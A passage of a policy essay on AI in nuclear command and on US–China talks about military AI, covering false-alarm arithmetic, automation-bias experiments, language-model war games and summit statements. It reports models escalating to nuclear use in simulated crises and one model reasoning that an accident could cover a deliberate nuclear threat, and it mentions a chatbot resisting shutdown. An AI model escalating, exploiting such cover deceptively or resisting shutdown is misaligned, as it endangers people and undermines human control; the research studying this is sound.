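In the version of the essay in CISS's June 2026 collection, Qi suggests arrangements such as mutual promises not to use nuclear weapons first. The China-US Focus version omits this remedy. Such promises would address the temptation to strike, but a government that already fears for its missiles may not believe the other side's promise.

### How often would an alarm be right?

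Some simple arithmetic shows how much a leader depends on the attack assessment. The figures are illustrative and don't describe any real warning system.

Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Even with error rates this low, the chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm went off.

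If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, a million such days would bring one attack on average and about 100 false alarms, so about 1% of alarms would be real. If the chance is one in a thousand, a million days would bring 1,000 attacks on average. The system would detect 990 of them and again give about 100 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms would be real.

With *p* as the chance of an attack on a given day, the calculation is:

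Chance that an alarm is right = 0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*))

An alarm is more likely to be right than wrong once *p* is above roughly one in 10,000.

The alarm would look the same in both cases. A leader with only minutes to decide would have to estimate *p* from other evidence, such as troop movements, intelligence reports and the rival's recent threats. History is little help, because no nuclear power has launched a nuclear attack on another. A crisis probably makes an attack more likely, but it may also make false alarms more common, since both sides will be moving forces and perhaps jamming each other's sensors. A leader who fears losing the country's missiles also has a reason not to wait for better evidence.

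A warning model that displayed "91%" wouldn't solve this problem. To calculate the figure, its designers would have had to assume some value for *p*, or train the model on data that contained such an assumption. The leader might not know the assumption and would have no time to question it.

Better detection would hardly help. Even if the system detected every attack, an alarm in the one-in-a-million case would be right only about 1% of the time. Reducing false alarms would help more. NSCAI hoped that AI could eliminate some of them. If it eliminated nine in ten, the share of alarms that were right would rise to about 9%, so most would still be false.

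A second sensor would make much more difference. If an independent system with the same error rates also reported an attack, the chance that the attack was real would rise from 1% to 99%, because two unrelated false alarms would almost never happen on the same day. This is a good reason for the American warning network to combine sensors that work on different physical principles.

AI in the fusion step could weaken that protection. The 99% figure assumes that the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. If one model interprets both the radar and the infrared data, a flaw in the model could produce matching false alarms, which officers would mistake for independent confirmation.

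### Do people correct the machine?

Keeping a person in the chain is most useful if that person can recognise when the software is wrong. But people may follow its bad advice (automation bias) or reject its good advice (algorithm aversion).

Both have contributed to military disasters. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people, partly because their automated systems failed to identify aircraft correctly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, add that the established practice was to rely on the automated settings. The opposite happened in 1988, when the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

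Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst. They changed their first answer in 23% of these rounds.

People's background in AI affected how likely they were to change their answer in response to its advice. The estimated chance was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the AI was often right, so these figures measure how much its advice influenced people, not how often it did harm.

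A later test of cadets at West Point, the American military academy, comes closer to measuring harm. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets the same task and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets changed to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and civilians did so 9% of the time. These percentages include rounds when the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

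Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this is probably an overestimate. They describe the rounds they counted as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they count 516 such rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. If the count includes all the easy rounds with advice, some cadets recorded as rejecting correct advice had been right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed.

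The cadets' results suggest that training might reduce automation bias, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. But the experiment's conditions were very different from those of nuclear command. The participants were students who looked at pictures of aircraft and received a little course credit for finishing the survey. A missile-warning officer would have to interpret ambiguous data under far greater pressure, and might have no guide to check it against. The experiment also couldn't show whether people notice a danger when the machine gives no alarm.

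Long periods without a false alarm could also make automation bias worse in nuclear warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. In the illustrative example, officers would see the system perform correctly every day for about 27 years before its first false alarm, which would give them good reason to trust it.

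### What language models do in simulated crises

Other researchers have studied the advice that officers might receive. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

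At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the scenario, because the deadlines were part of the stories he gave the models. Still, the result is uncomfortable because a nuclear warning would come with a very short deadline.

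All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulations. Two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

The games probably make the models look more warlike than they would be as advisers. Under Payne's rules, whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore have fallen further behind. Payne also acknowledges that twenty-one games is a small number. And because the models played the leaders, his experiment can't show whether a human president would have rejected their choices.

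Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler test that is more like asking for advice. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers prompted eight models to recommend one of several fixed options for a particular country. They ran every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

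In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended use most often, at 1.9% of the time. This is much lower than Payne's 95%, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a game with many turns gives each side repeated chances to use a nuclear weapon, while Jensen and colleagues asked about a single decision.

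Inconsistent answers may be a bigger problem for an officer. All five runs agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, so someone who asked again could easily have received different advice. The models ran at a setting that allows some random variation, and armed forces could choose one that allows less. But the answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike also made three models recommend nuclear options more often. Some of these differences may make strategic sense, but the benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't separate good judgement from bias.

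The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a test that put nine models in the last round of the same crisis and changed only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. There is no obvious strategic reason for that difference.

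Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed war games for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, helped compare language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. This gives some reason to want a human in charge, but the people and the models made their decisions separately. None of these experiments tested whether an officer in a nuclear crisis would overrule bad advice from a language model.

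### Keep AI out, or set limits for each step?

A ban on AI anywhere in NC3 would avoid many of these dangers. For example, officers couldn't put too much trust in a warning model because they wouldn't have one. A ban would also be simple to state, and governments wouldn't have to predict which uses might become dangerous in combination.

A ban would also rule out helpful uses, including software that reduces false alarms. Governments would have to agree on what counts as AI, which is difficult because sensors have long relied on software to process their data. The United States already plans to use AI to support its nuclear commanders.

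Sun Chenghao, whose essay is also in CISS's collection, calls a complete ban "unrealistic" and thinks both countries should consider the possible benefits of AI in nuclear systems. He would divide these systems, and the conflicts in which leaders might use them, into separate steps. The two countries would assess the risks at each step and then agree on red lines. Sun doesn't say what those red lines should be, but the arithmetic and the experiments suggest some possibilities:

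- Software may flag a possible attack, but officers must judge whether it is real.
- Data from at least two kinds of sensor must reach those officers without passing through the same AI model.
- Every set of options must include waiting and contacting the other side.
- Leaders may not authorise software in advance to launch if certain conditions occur.

Limits like these fit Qi's description of AI at many points in the system. They would also permit uses that make false alarms less likely. But each government would have to decide, and perhaps reveal, where a person must take part. Each rule would be another promise that the other side couldn't easily check.

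Kahl's worry that inspections expose weaknesses is especially serious in NC3, where an inspection could make war more likely. If Washington feared that Beijing had learned how to blind the U.S. warning system, it might feel pressure to launch earlier in a crisis. Beijing might feel the same pressure if the roles were reversed.

Even a cooperative government would struggle to prove that people control its nuclear launches. It could change the software as soon as inspectors left. If the software included a neural network, inspectors couldn't tell from the code alone how it would respond to an unfamiliar signal. They might confirm that the system needs a person's approval, but not whether that person would have ten minutes or thirty seconds to decide, or would be willing to refuse.

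Governments could still exchange some useful information without inspections. Each could publish the steps at which a person must approve what the software proposes, or describe how it trains officers to question an alarm. Qi suggests that the two countries might eventually share some of their testing and validation practices. They could, for instance, exchange instructions for a drill in which officers receive a convincing false alarm and must look for evidence against it. The documents wouldn't prove that anyone followed them, but each side could learn from the other's precautions.

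The two governments could also explain accidents when they happen. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving what the American account calls "super intelligence". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangement can't be enforced or verified, and considers it a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

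Three months before the agreement, Qi had proposed a channel for officials to find out whether a dangerous malfunction was real, whether someone had faked it and whether it was spreading. They wouldn't use it to assign blame or resolve the whole crisis. A message might include the time of the incident, the part of the system affected, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the problem.

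Payne's games illustrate why such messages might help, and why a rival might not believe them. When an accident made a model's action more extreme, only that model was told it was an accident, so the action looked like deliberate escalation to its opponent. But in one game, Claude reasoned that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A government could try the same trick. Details that the rival can check against its own satellite or radar data would therefore be more useful than an assurance that the incident was a mistake.

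### Technical problems that scientists already study

The experiments give new examples of problems on the Singapore agendas. One is robustness, which a model lacks if its advice on a nuclear strike changes with the language of the question. The agendas also cover people's ability to interrupt an AI system, but the West Point experiment shows that oversight also depends on the person, because an officer who believes a false alarm won't use the off switch.

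Calibration is another shared problem. A model is well calibrated if the events to which it gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Weather forecasters can check their calibration because they soon find out whether it rained, but a nuclear warning model has had no attacks to compare with its predictions. Engineers could test it on simulated attacks, but the results would depend on how closely the simulation resembled a real one. The Singapore research on honest explanations is related, since a stated probability can mislead an officer just as a stated reason can.

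Sun's essay shows how easily these problems can be discussed separately. He names loss of control, "hallucinations" (plausible but false statements) and the difficulty of interpreting large models as technical risks that China and the United States share. But he lists them under non-military cooperation, apart from his proposal for red lines in NC3. The same fault can make a chatbot invent a source for a student or a model invent a fact while summarising intelligence for a president.

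Researchers could study part of the nuclear problem without any military data. They might ask volunteers to watch for an event that occurs once in thousands of trials, with help from a program that is almost always right. American and Chinese laboratories could run the same experiment and compare how often people accept the program's false alarms and how often they miss a real event because the program gave no warning. The West Point experiment couldn't test for these missed events.

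## What has been agreed on autonomous weapons and other military AI?

The 2024 statement applies only to nuclear weapons. The United States and China have published no detailed joint rule for the drones, missiles and planning software that armies use in non-nuclear wars, and they differ on what human control requires.

### A commander's judgement or an operator's veto

Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon rewrote it in January 2023, and the White House has since told the Pentagon to update it. Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to commanders as well as operators, so a commander can exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area, the period and the kind of target, then let the weapon find the target itself.

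The directive is stricter than that phrase suggests. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before troops use them. Engineers must design each weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and to break off or request instructions if it can't. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised guns that defend ships against incoming missiles.

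Chinese diplomats set out the five-part definition of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in working papers for UN weapons talks. China's separate December 2021 position paper on military AI is mainly about relations between powerful states. In a passage that Lonergan quotes, the Chinese government warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and of damage to trust. It also asked major countries to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Biden and Xi used the same words in Lima three years later, so Beijing may have supplied that wording.

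The United States and China could both promise human control over a loitering munition and mean different things. Suppose a commander sends one to search ten square kilometres for enemy radars for an hour, and an operator can call it back by radio. Both governments would probably accept that people control this weapon. If the enemy jams the radio, the operator can no longer call it back, and the two governments could disagree about whether people still control it.

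The American directive could still allow the attack, because the commander had already judged the area and the targets. Its rule against selecting new targets after losing contact applies only to semi-autonomous weapons. Under the Chinese definitions, the munition no longer looks "acceptable", since nobody can intervene. But it isn't "unacceptable" either, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn in flight. The Chinese categories have no clear place for it, although jamming is an obvious reason to give a drone autonomy.

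### AI talks led by economic officials

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 led to an agreement between the US and Chinese presidents to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Before the visit, Wang (2026), in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, warned that the two sides might struggle to agree on military AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the dialogue on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of developing and governing AI but didn't mention armed forces. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) describes misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs as a shared concern.

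American officials made a more specific proposal in September, shortly before Xi visited the White House. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, the Americans suggested a dialogue in which each country could notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan reports that Bessent said the purpose was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

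China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes these exchanges as part of economic and trade consultations. That may help explain why the two governments have announced so little about weapons, since a treasury secretary has no authority over how an army uses drones.

On 25 September, Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called AI "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for it, and said the next exchange would take place by November. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives Beijing's list of outcomes, which includes the same two items but uses the term AI.

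The Chinese readout also included a principle that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan considers this an echo of the 2024 statement. The new principle covers far more technology, and could apply to both a chatbot that resists being switched off and a drone that picks its own targets. But it doesn't identify any decision that a person must make.

The governments also did not define an "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Specialists who spoke to VOA, a US government-funded broadcaster, gave mostly civilian examples, such as an AI agent that breaks into websites or a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. Sisson said news of an incident in nuclear command should also reach both leaders quickly. A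 drone firing on the wrong ship might count too, but nothing in the published descriptions requires either military to report it.

By 11 November, Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also expected them to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The first topic mainly concerns AI companies, since armies don't release their targeting software to the public. The second could include weapons, but Sputnik's short report doesn't mention any.

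It is unclear whether officials held the November session of the dialogue, which VOA had expected around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met there, but news reports of the trip do not describe a separate session. It is therefore also unclear whether military AI was on the session's formal agenda.

### Three versions of one understanding

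On 20 November, the day after the presidents met, Bessent told the American channel CNBC that they had agreed on a principle for military AI. He put it in three ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
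- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Taken literally, these are three different rules. The table applies each of them to four imaginary cases.

| Case | A human in "any military decisions" | No autonomy in "major military actions" | A human in the launch of any "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software orders an invasion | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
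| A general approves an air campaign, and software then picks every target | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| A drone on patrol fires at a foreign ship without asking anyone | Forbidden | Unclear | Probably allowed |
| Software reroutes supply trucks without asking anyone | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The first version would be hard to reconcile with American policy, unless a commander's judgement before launch counts as involvement in everything the weapon does afterwards. Bessent used "major" in the other two, so he probably meant something narrower than "any military decisions".

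"Major" could describe the size of an action or its consequences. One shot at a patrol ship is a small action, but it could start a war. The governments would also have to agree on who decides what is major, because a country that had fired such a shot would have good reason to call it minor. Kahl's earlier proposal avoids this problem for peacetime encounters at sea and in the air by requiring a human to authorise any use of weapons in them.

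"Involved" is just as loose, since it could include the purely formal approval that Sun warned about.

Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must remain with people. He also wanted more concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. These would help negotiators test a word like "major" before putting it in an agreement.

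Bessent's argument that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" seems too optimistic. Liao said that the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can, and human approval takes time. A commander who expected the other side to skip human approval would have a reason to skip it too. The two countries were also quarrelling over the technology itself. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, over Beijing's objections.

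### Has Beijing confirmed it?

VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. The White House had not yet published a readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the summit.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that China and the United States agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. On AI, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) carries a similar account from Reuters.

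Xi's sentence only weakly confirms what Bessent said. Xi was describing what the two countries should do, not what they had agreed to do. He had endorsed much the same principle in September, and he does not mention armed forces in either account of his remarks on AI.

Trump was vaguer than Bessent. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI because it might be "too super", but he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported the announcement as a remark that the two countries "could" work together on safeguards.

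Bessent called the understanding one of the major achievements of the trip, but he had a reason to emphasise it, because Trump had returned from Asia with few concrete results. But Beijing's silence isn't a denial. After Lima, China confirmed the sentence on military AI only through a spokesperson, and a similar confirmation now would make Bessent's account much stronger. For now, it seems likely that the presidents discussed human involvement in military decisions, but it is much less certain that they agreed on a rule.

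### How the two countries signed and voted

Larger groups of countries have written more detailed texts on military AI, including three at the REAIM summits. The United States and China both endorsed the first, the 2023 Call to Action from The Hague, which asked governments to use military AI responsibly but contained few specifics. The United States endorsed the second, the Seoul Blueprint, but China did not. About 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed its final document, but neither the United States nor China was among them.

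The UN General Assembly has adopted several non-binding resolutions on military AI by public vote. Resolution 78/241, of December 2023, expressed concern about autonomous weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later, Resolution 79/239 affirmed that international law applies to military AI and requested views on uses other than autonomous weapons. The Assembly voted on autonomous weapons again in late 2025.

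| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2023 | For | Abstained |
| REAIM Blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | For | For |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| REAIM document, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

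The American position changed after Trump took office. According to VOA, he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That could explain why his government rejects texts written by dozens of countries while he talks about guardrails with Xi, since a deal between two presidents doesn't require him to accept a rule that smaller countries helped to write.

China's record is harder to explain. It voted for the 2024 resolution, which fits its wish for the UN to have a larger role in AI. But it has abstained on autonomous weapons, even though its diplomats have called for a ban on some of them. Perhaps Beijing worries that a majority in the General Assembly would choose a broader definition of these weapons than its own. The munition with the jammed radio would be a difficult case for China if other countries defined autonomous weapons as the Pentagon does.

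Both countries supported the Hague text and Resolution 79/239 of 2024, but this agreement is modest. Neither document required them to give up a weapon, and the resolution left autonomous weapons to other talks.

### Nuclear command after Lima

In late 2025 the General Assembly also passed a resolution on the risks of AI in NC3. It called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, and the United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it. Human control was already official US policy, so the American vote can't simply have been a rejection of it. The United States may have objected to other countries setting rules for its command system, though this is a guess.

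Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the three had met together. Their short joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), doesn't mention AI or nuclear command. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other three points are about UN reform, oil supplies and the International Criminal Court.

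The White House also published the declaration, as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Both governments therefore issued a joint text on other subjects on the day of the alleged understanding about military AI. This doesn't disprove Bessent's account, because he was describing the separate meeting between Trump and Xi, but it makes lack of time a less plausible explanation for the missing text.

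A sentence on human control over nuclear launch would have been easy to add, because all three countries had already accepted the principle in some form. It would also have extended the 2024 statement to Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

The promised nuclear dialogue could still take up AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and Trump wants China to join a new agreement. China has long said that the United States and Russia should make large cuts first. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

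China objects to limits on warheads. A rule about AI in nuclear command would not change the size of any arsenal, so China could accept one without giving up its demand for American and Russian cuts. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, according to Kang. The leaders left it out of their declaration, but it could be useful if one country's warning model falsely detected an attack by another.

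## Did the 2024 statement narrow the split?

If the Lima statement had brought the security experts and the scientists closer together, lists published after November 2024 should differ from earlier ones. Three recent texts help with the comparison. More than 200 scientists and politicians signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition, in September 2025, and its organisers gave examples of red lines on a separate page of frequently asked questions (FAQ). Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) suggested an agenda for the official talks. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, drafted his *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* with the help of an AI model he calls Astra.

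In the table, "no" for the Singapore agendas means nuclear launch isn't one of their main topics. The Shanghai entry relies on the organisers' summary.

| Date | List | Names nuclear launch? | Cites the 2024 statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Fu and Allen | No | – |
| March 2024 | IDAIS Beijing | No | – |
| April 2024 | Brookings | Yes | – |
| September 2024 | IDAIS Venice | No | – |
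| 2025 and 2026 | Singapore Consensus, both editions | No | No |
| July 2025 | IDAIS Shanghai | No | No |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed text | No | No |
| September 2025 | Global Call, FAQ | Yes | Yes |
| October 2025 | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations | No | No |
| April 2026 | IDAIS London | No | No |
| June 2026 | Sun, in the CISS collection | Yes | Yes |
| June and September 2026 | Xiao, two essays | No | No |
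| 2026 | Bishop | Yes | Yes |

One of the four earlier entries names nuclear launch. Three of the nine later ones do, and all three cite the 2024 statement. People who want to discuss the subject evidently find the statement useful, but there is little sign that it persuaded others to do so. The sample is too small and varied for the proportions to mean much.

### Sun's plan to extend the statement

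Sun Chenghao's essay in the CISS collection builds the most on the statement. He wants China and the United States to encourage other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, to adopt the same principle, and to promote it together at the United Nations. He would also extend the principle beyond nuclear weapons to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential". He thinks Trump's wish to be seen as a peace president creates an opening for these steps.

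Adding more countries would change less than it seems. Britain and France joined the broader allied pledge of 2022, so they have already promised more than they would by accepting the Lima wording. Russia has also accepted human control in some form. A joint text would still be worth having, because a government can abandon a remark by one of its officials more easily than a sentence it has negotiated with its rivals.

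Extending the principle to other weapons could matter more. Sun leaves it to unofficial talks to define these weapons, but anti-satellite weapons seem a plausible candidate. If software destroyed a missile-warning satellite without human authorisation, the country that lost it might expect a nuclear attack, yet nobody would have broken the promise made in Lima. A rule that a person must authorise such an attack would close this gap. Negotiators would have to decide whether the rule also covered jamming the satellite or hacking its ground station, which both militaries might want to be able to do quickly.

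Sun would also deepen the principle through step-by-step red lines for nuclear systems, covering deployment as well as decisions. Deployment is worth examining separately because some mistakes happen long before a crisis. A president with ten minutes to decide can't do much about a warning model that an agency approved years earlier based on poor tests.

Other security experts have also treated the statement as a beginning. Kahl meant his promise not to interfere with NC3 as an addition to it. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* calls the agreement "only the starting point" for a discussion of early warning and decision support. One guest, Pranay Vaddi, was responsible for arms control on Biden's National Security Council. He recalled that nuclear specialists used to ask why they should discuss AI when they had more practical problems, such as how many weapons the country needed.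 The agreement between the two presidents may have given them a reason to take AI more seriously.

SIPRI (2025) was less satisfied with the emphasis on human control, noting that existing initiatives had mainly dealt with control over nuclear decisions. It wanted governments to go beyond the "human in the loop" and work out how much control they require. By November 2026 this had become a common theme. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), for example, is about how to put human control into practice.

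That same month Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, announced a project on AI measures that Beijing, different leaders in Washington and other nuclear powers might accept. Its *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there might be more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field. AI in nuclear command looks promising partly, and perhaps mainly, because traditional arms control is doing so badly. New START has expired, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document.

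The 2024 statement gave security experts a sentence that both governments had accepted, so a new proposal could look like a next step instead of a new demand. But most of them would probably have written about nuclear command anyway, since the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had reached the same principle months before Lima.

### More attention to cyberattacks and pathogens

It is also possible that the presidents settled the easiest military question and left experts to move on to other subjects. Sun's essay gives this some support. He advises the two governments to promote and deepen the principles they already share on military issues, "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He sees much more room for cooperation on non-military risks, such as terrorists' use of AI or AI's effects on jobs.

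Sun's reasons are different, though. He thinks the nuclear question is still open, but that the next steps are too hard for now because nuclear forces are secret, promises are difficult to verify and the two countries don't trust each other.

CISS has run a dialogue on military AI since 2019, but its interests have spread, and only one of the five essays in its collection, Qi's, is mainly about military applications. The others cover AI safety, cooperation in general, artificial general intelligence and disinformation. In the opening essay, Xiao singles out cyberattacks and biological misuse, which she takes from the International AI Safety Report. She mentions military AI more briefly, as an area for confidence-building measures.

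In her September article, Xiao goes further in this direction and organises the whole agenda around the report's three categories: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. She would start with misuse, and suggests that the two countries identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. She says the scientists at IDAIS are already discussing many of the technical issues, and that the main obstacles are political.

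Hass and Edelman described a similar shift on the Brookings podcast of 1 July 2026. Hass said the "most animating" issues seemed to be AI's ability to amplify cyber threats and threats to critical infrastructure. Edelman added biological terrorism, which he had heard about from Chinese experts among others, though he thought it a "tall order" for Xi and Trump to discuss something so sensitive. Neither mentioned the 2024 statement, even when Hass drew lessons from the Biden administration's talks with China. If they thought the statement had freed the agenda for other topics, that would have been an obvious moment to say so, although a short podcast leaves a lot out.

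Interest in these topics also began before Lima. Brookings put pathogens and attacks on power grids on its list in April 2024. Some experts still want to discuss nuclear weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University included red lines for AI in nuclear command in her May 2026 suggestions, along with cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control. In September, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, proposed steps on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

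The two agendas have therefore come somewhat closer, but mostly because security experts have adopted the scientists' topics. The 2024 statement probably deserves little credit for that.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the strongest evidence of movement in the other direction. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organised it because they wanted governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and the computer scientists Bengio, Hinton and Yao among the first signatories. The campaign later counted more than 300 prominent supporters on its main page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges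 pour l'IA*.

The text they signed mentions neither nuclear command nor autonomous weapons. Its closest reference is to "national and international security concerns", in a list that also includes engineered pandemics and mass unemployment.

The FAQ is much more specific, with eight examples of red lines. The first would prohibit governments from delegating nuclear launch authority, "or critical command-and-control decisions", to AI. The organisers add that the United States and China have already agreed on this principle. This overstates the agreement, because the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the FAQ's rule could also cover decisions made earlier in a crisis.

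Their second example is a ban on weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. SpaceDaily also reported that the letter's creators gave nuclear arsenals and lethal autonomous weapons as examples.

Several other examples closely resemble the Beijing red lines. One prohibits AI that copies or significantly improves itself without human authorisation, which the organisers credit to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists. Another covers help with weapons of mass destruction and, like the Beijing text, refers to the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The FAQ puts a promise by two presidents on the same list as the scientists' rules, which none of the IDAIS statements had done.

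But the statement may not have been what made this possible. The organisers also named autonomous weapons, although they could cite no agreement between Washington and Beijing on that subject. If they had needed such an agreement to justify naming a military subject, they would probably have left that one out. They had another reason to include it, because Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, had campaigned against autonomous weapons since at least 2015.

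There is also no way to tell how the signatories felt about the examples. Many of them had also signed the Beijing red lines, including Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, and Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. Yao had signed all three of the first IDAIS statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. A sentence on nuclear weapons might be politically risky for Chinese scientists in particular, and the text they signed didn't contain one. The Global Call is therefore not evidence that the Lima statement made the subject safe for them.

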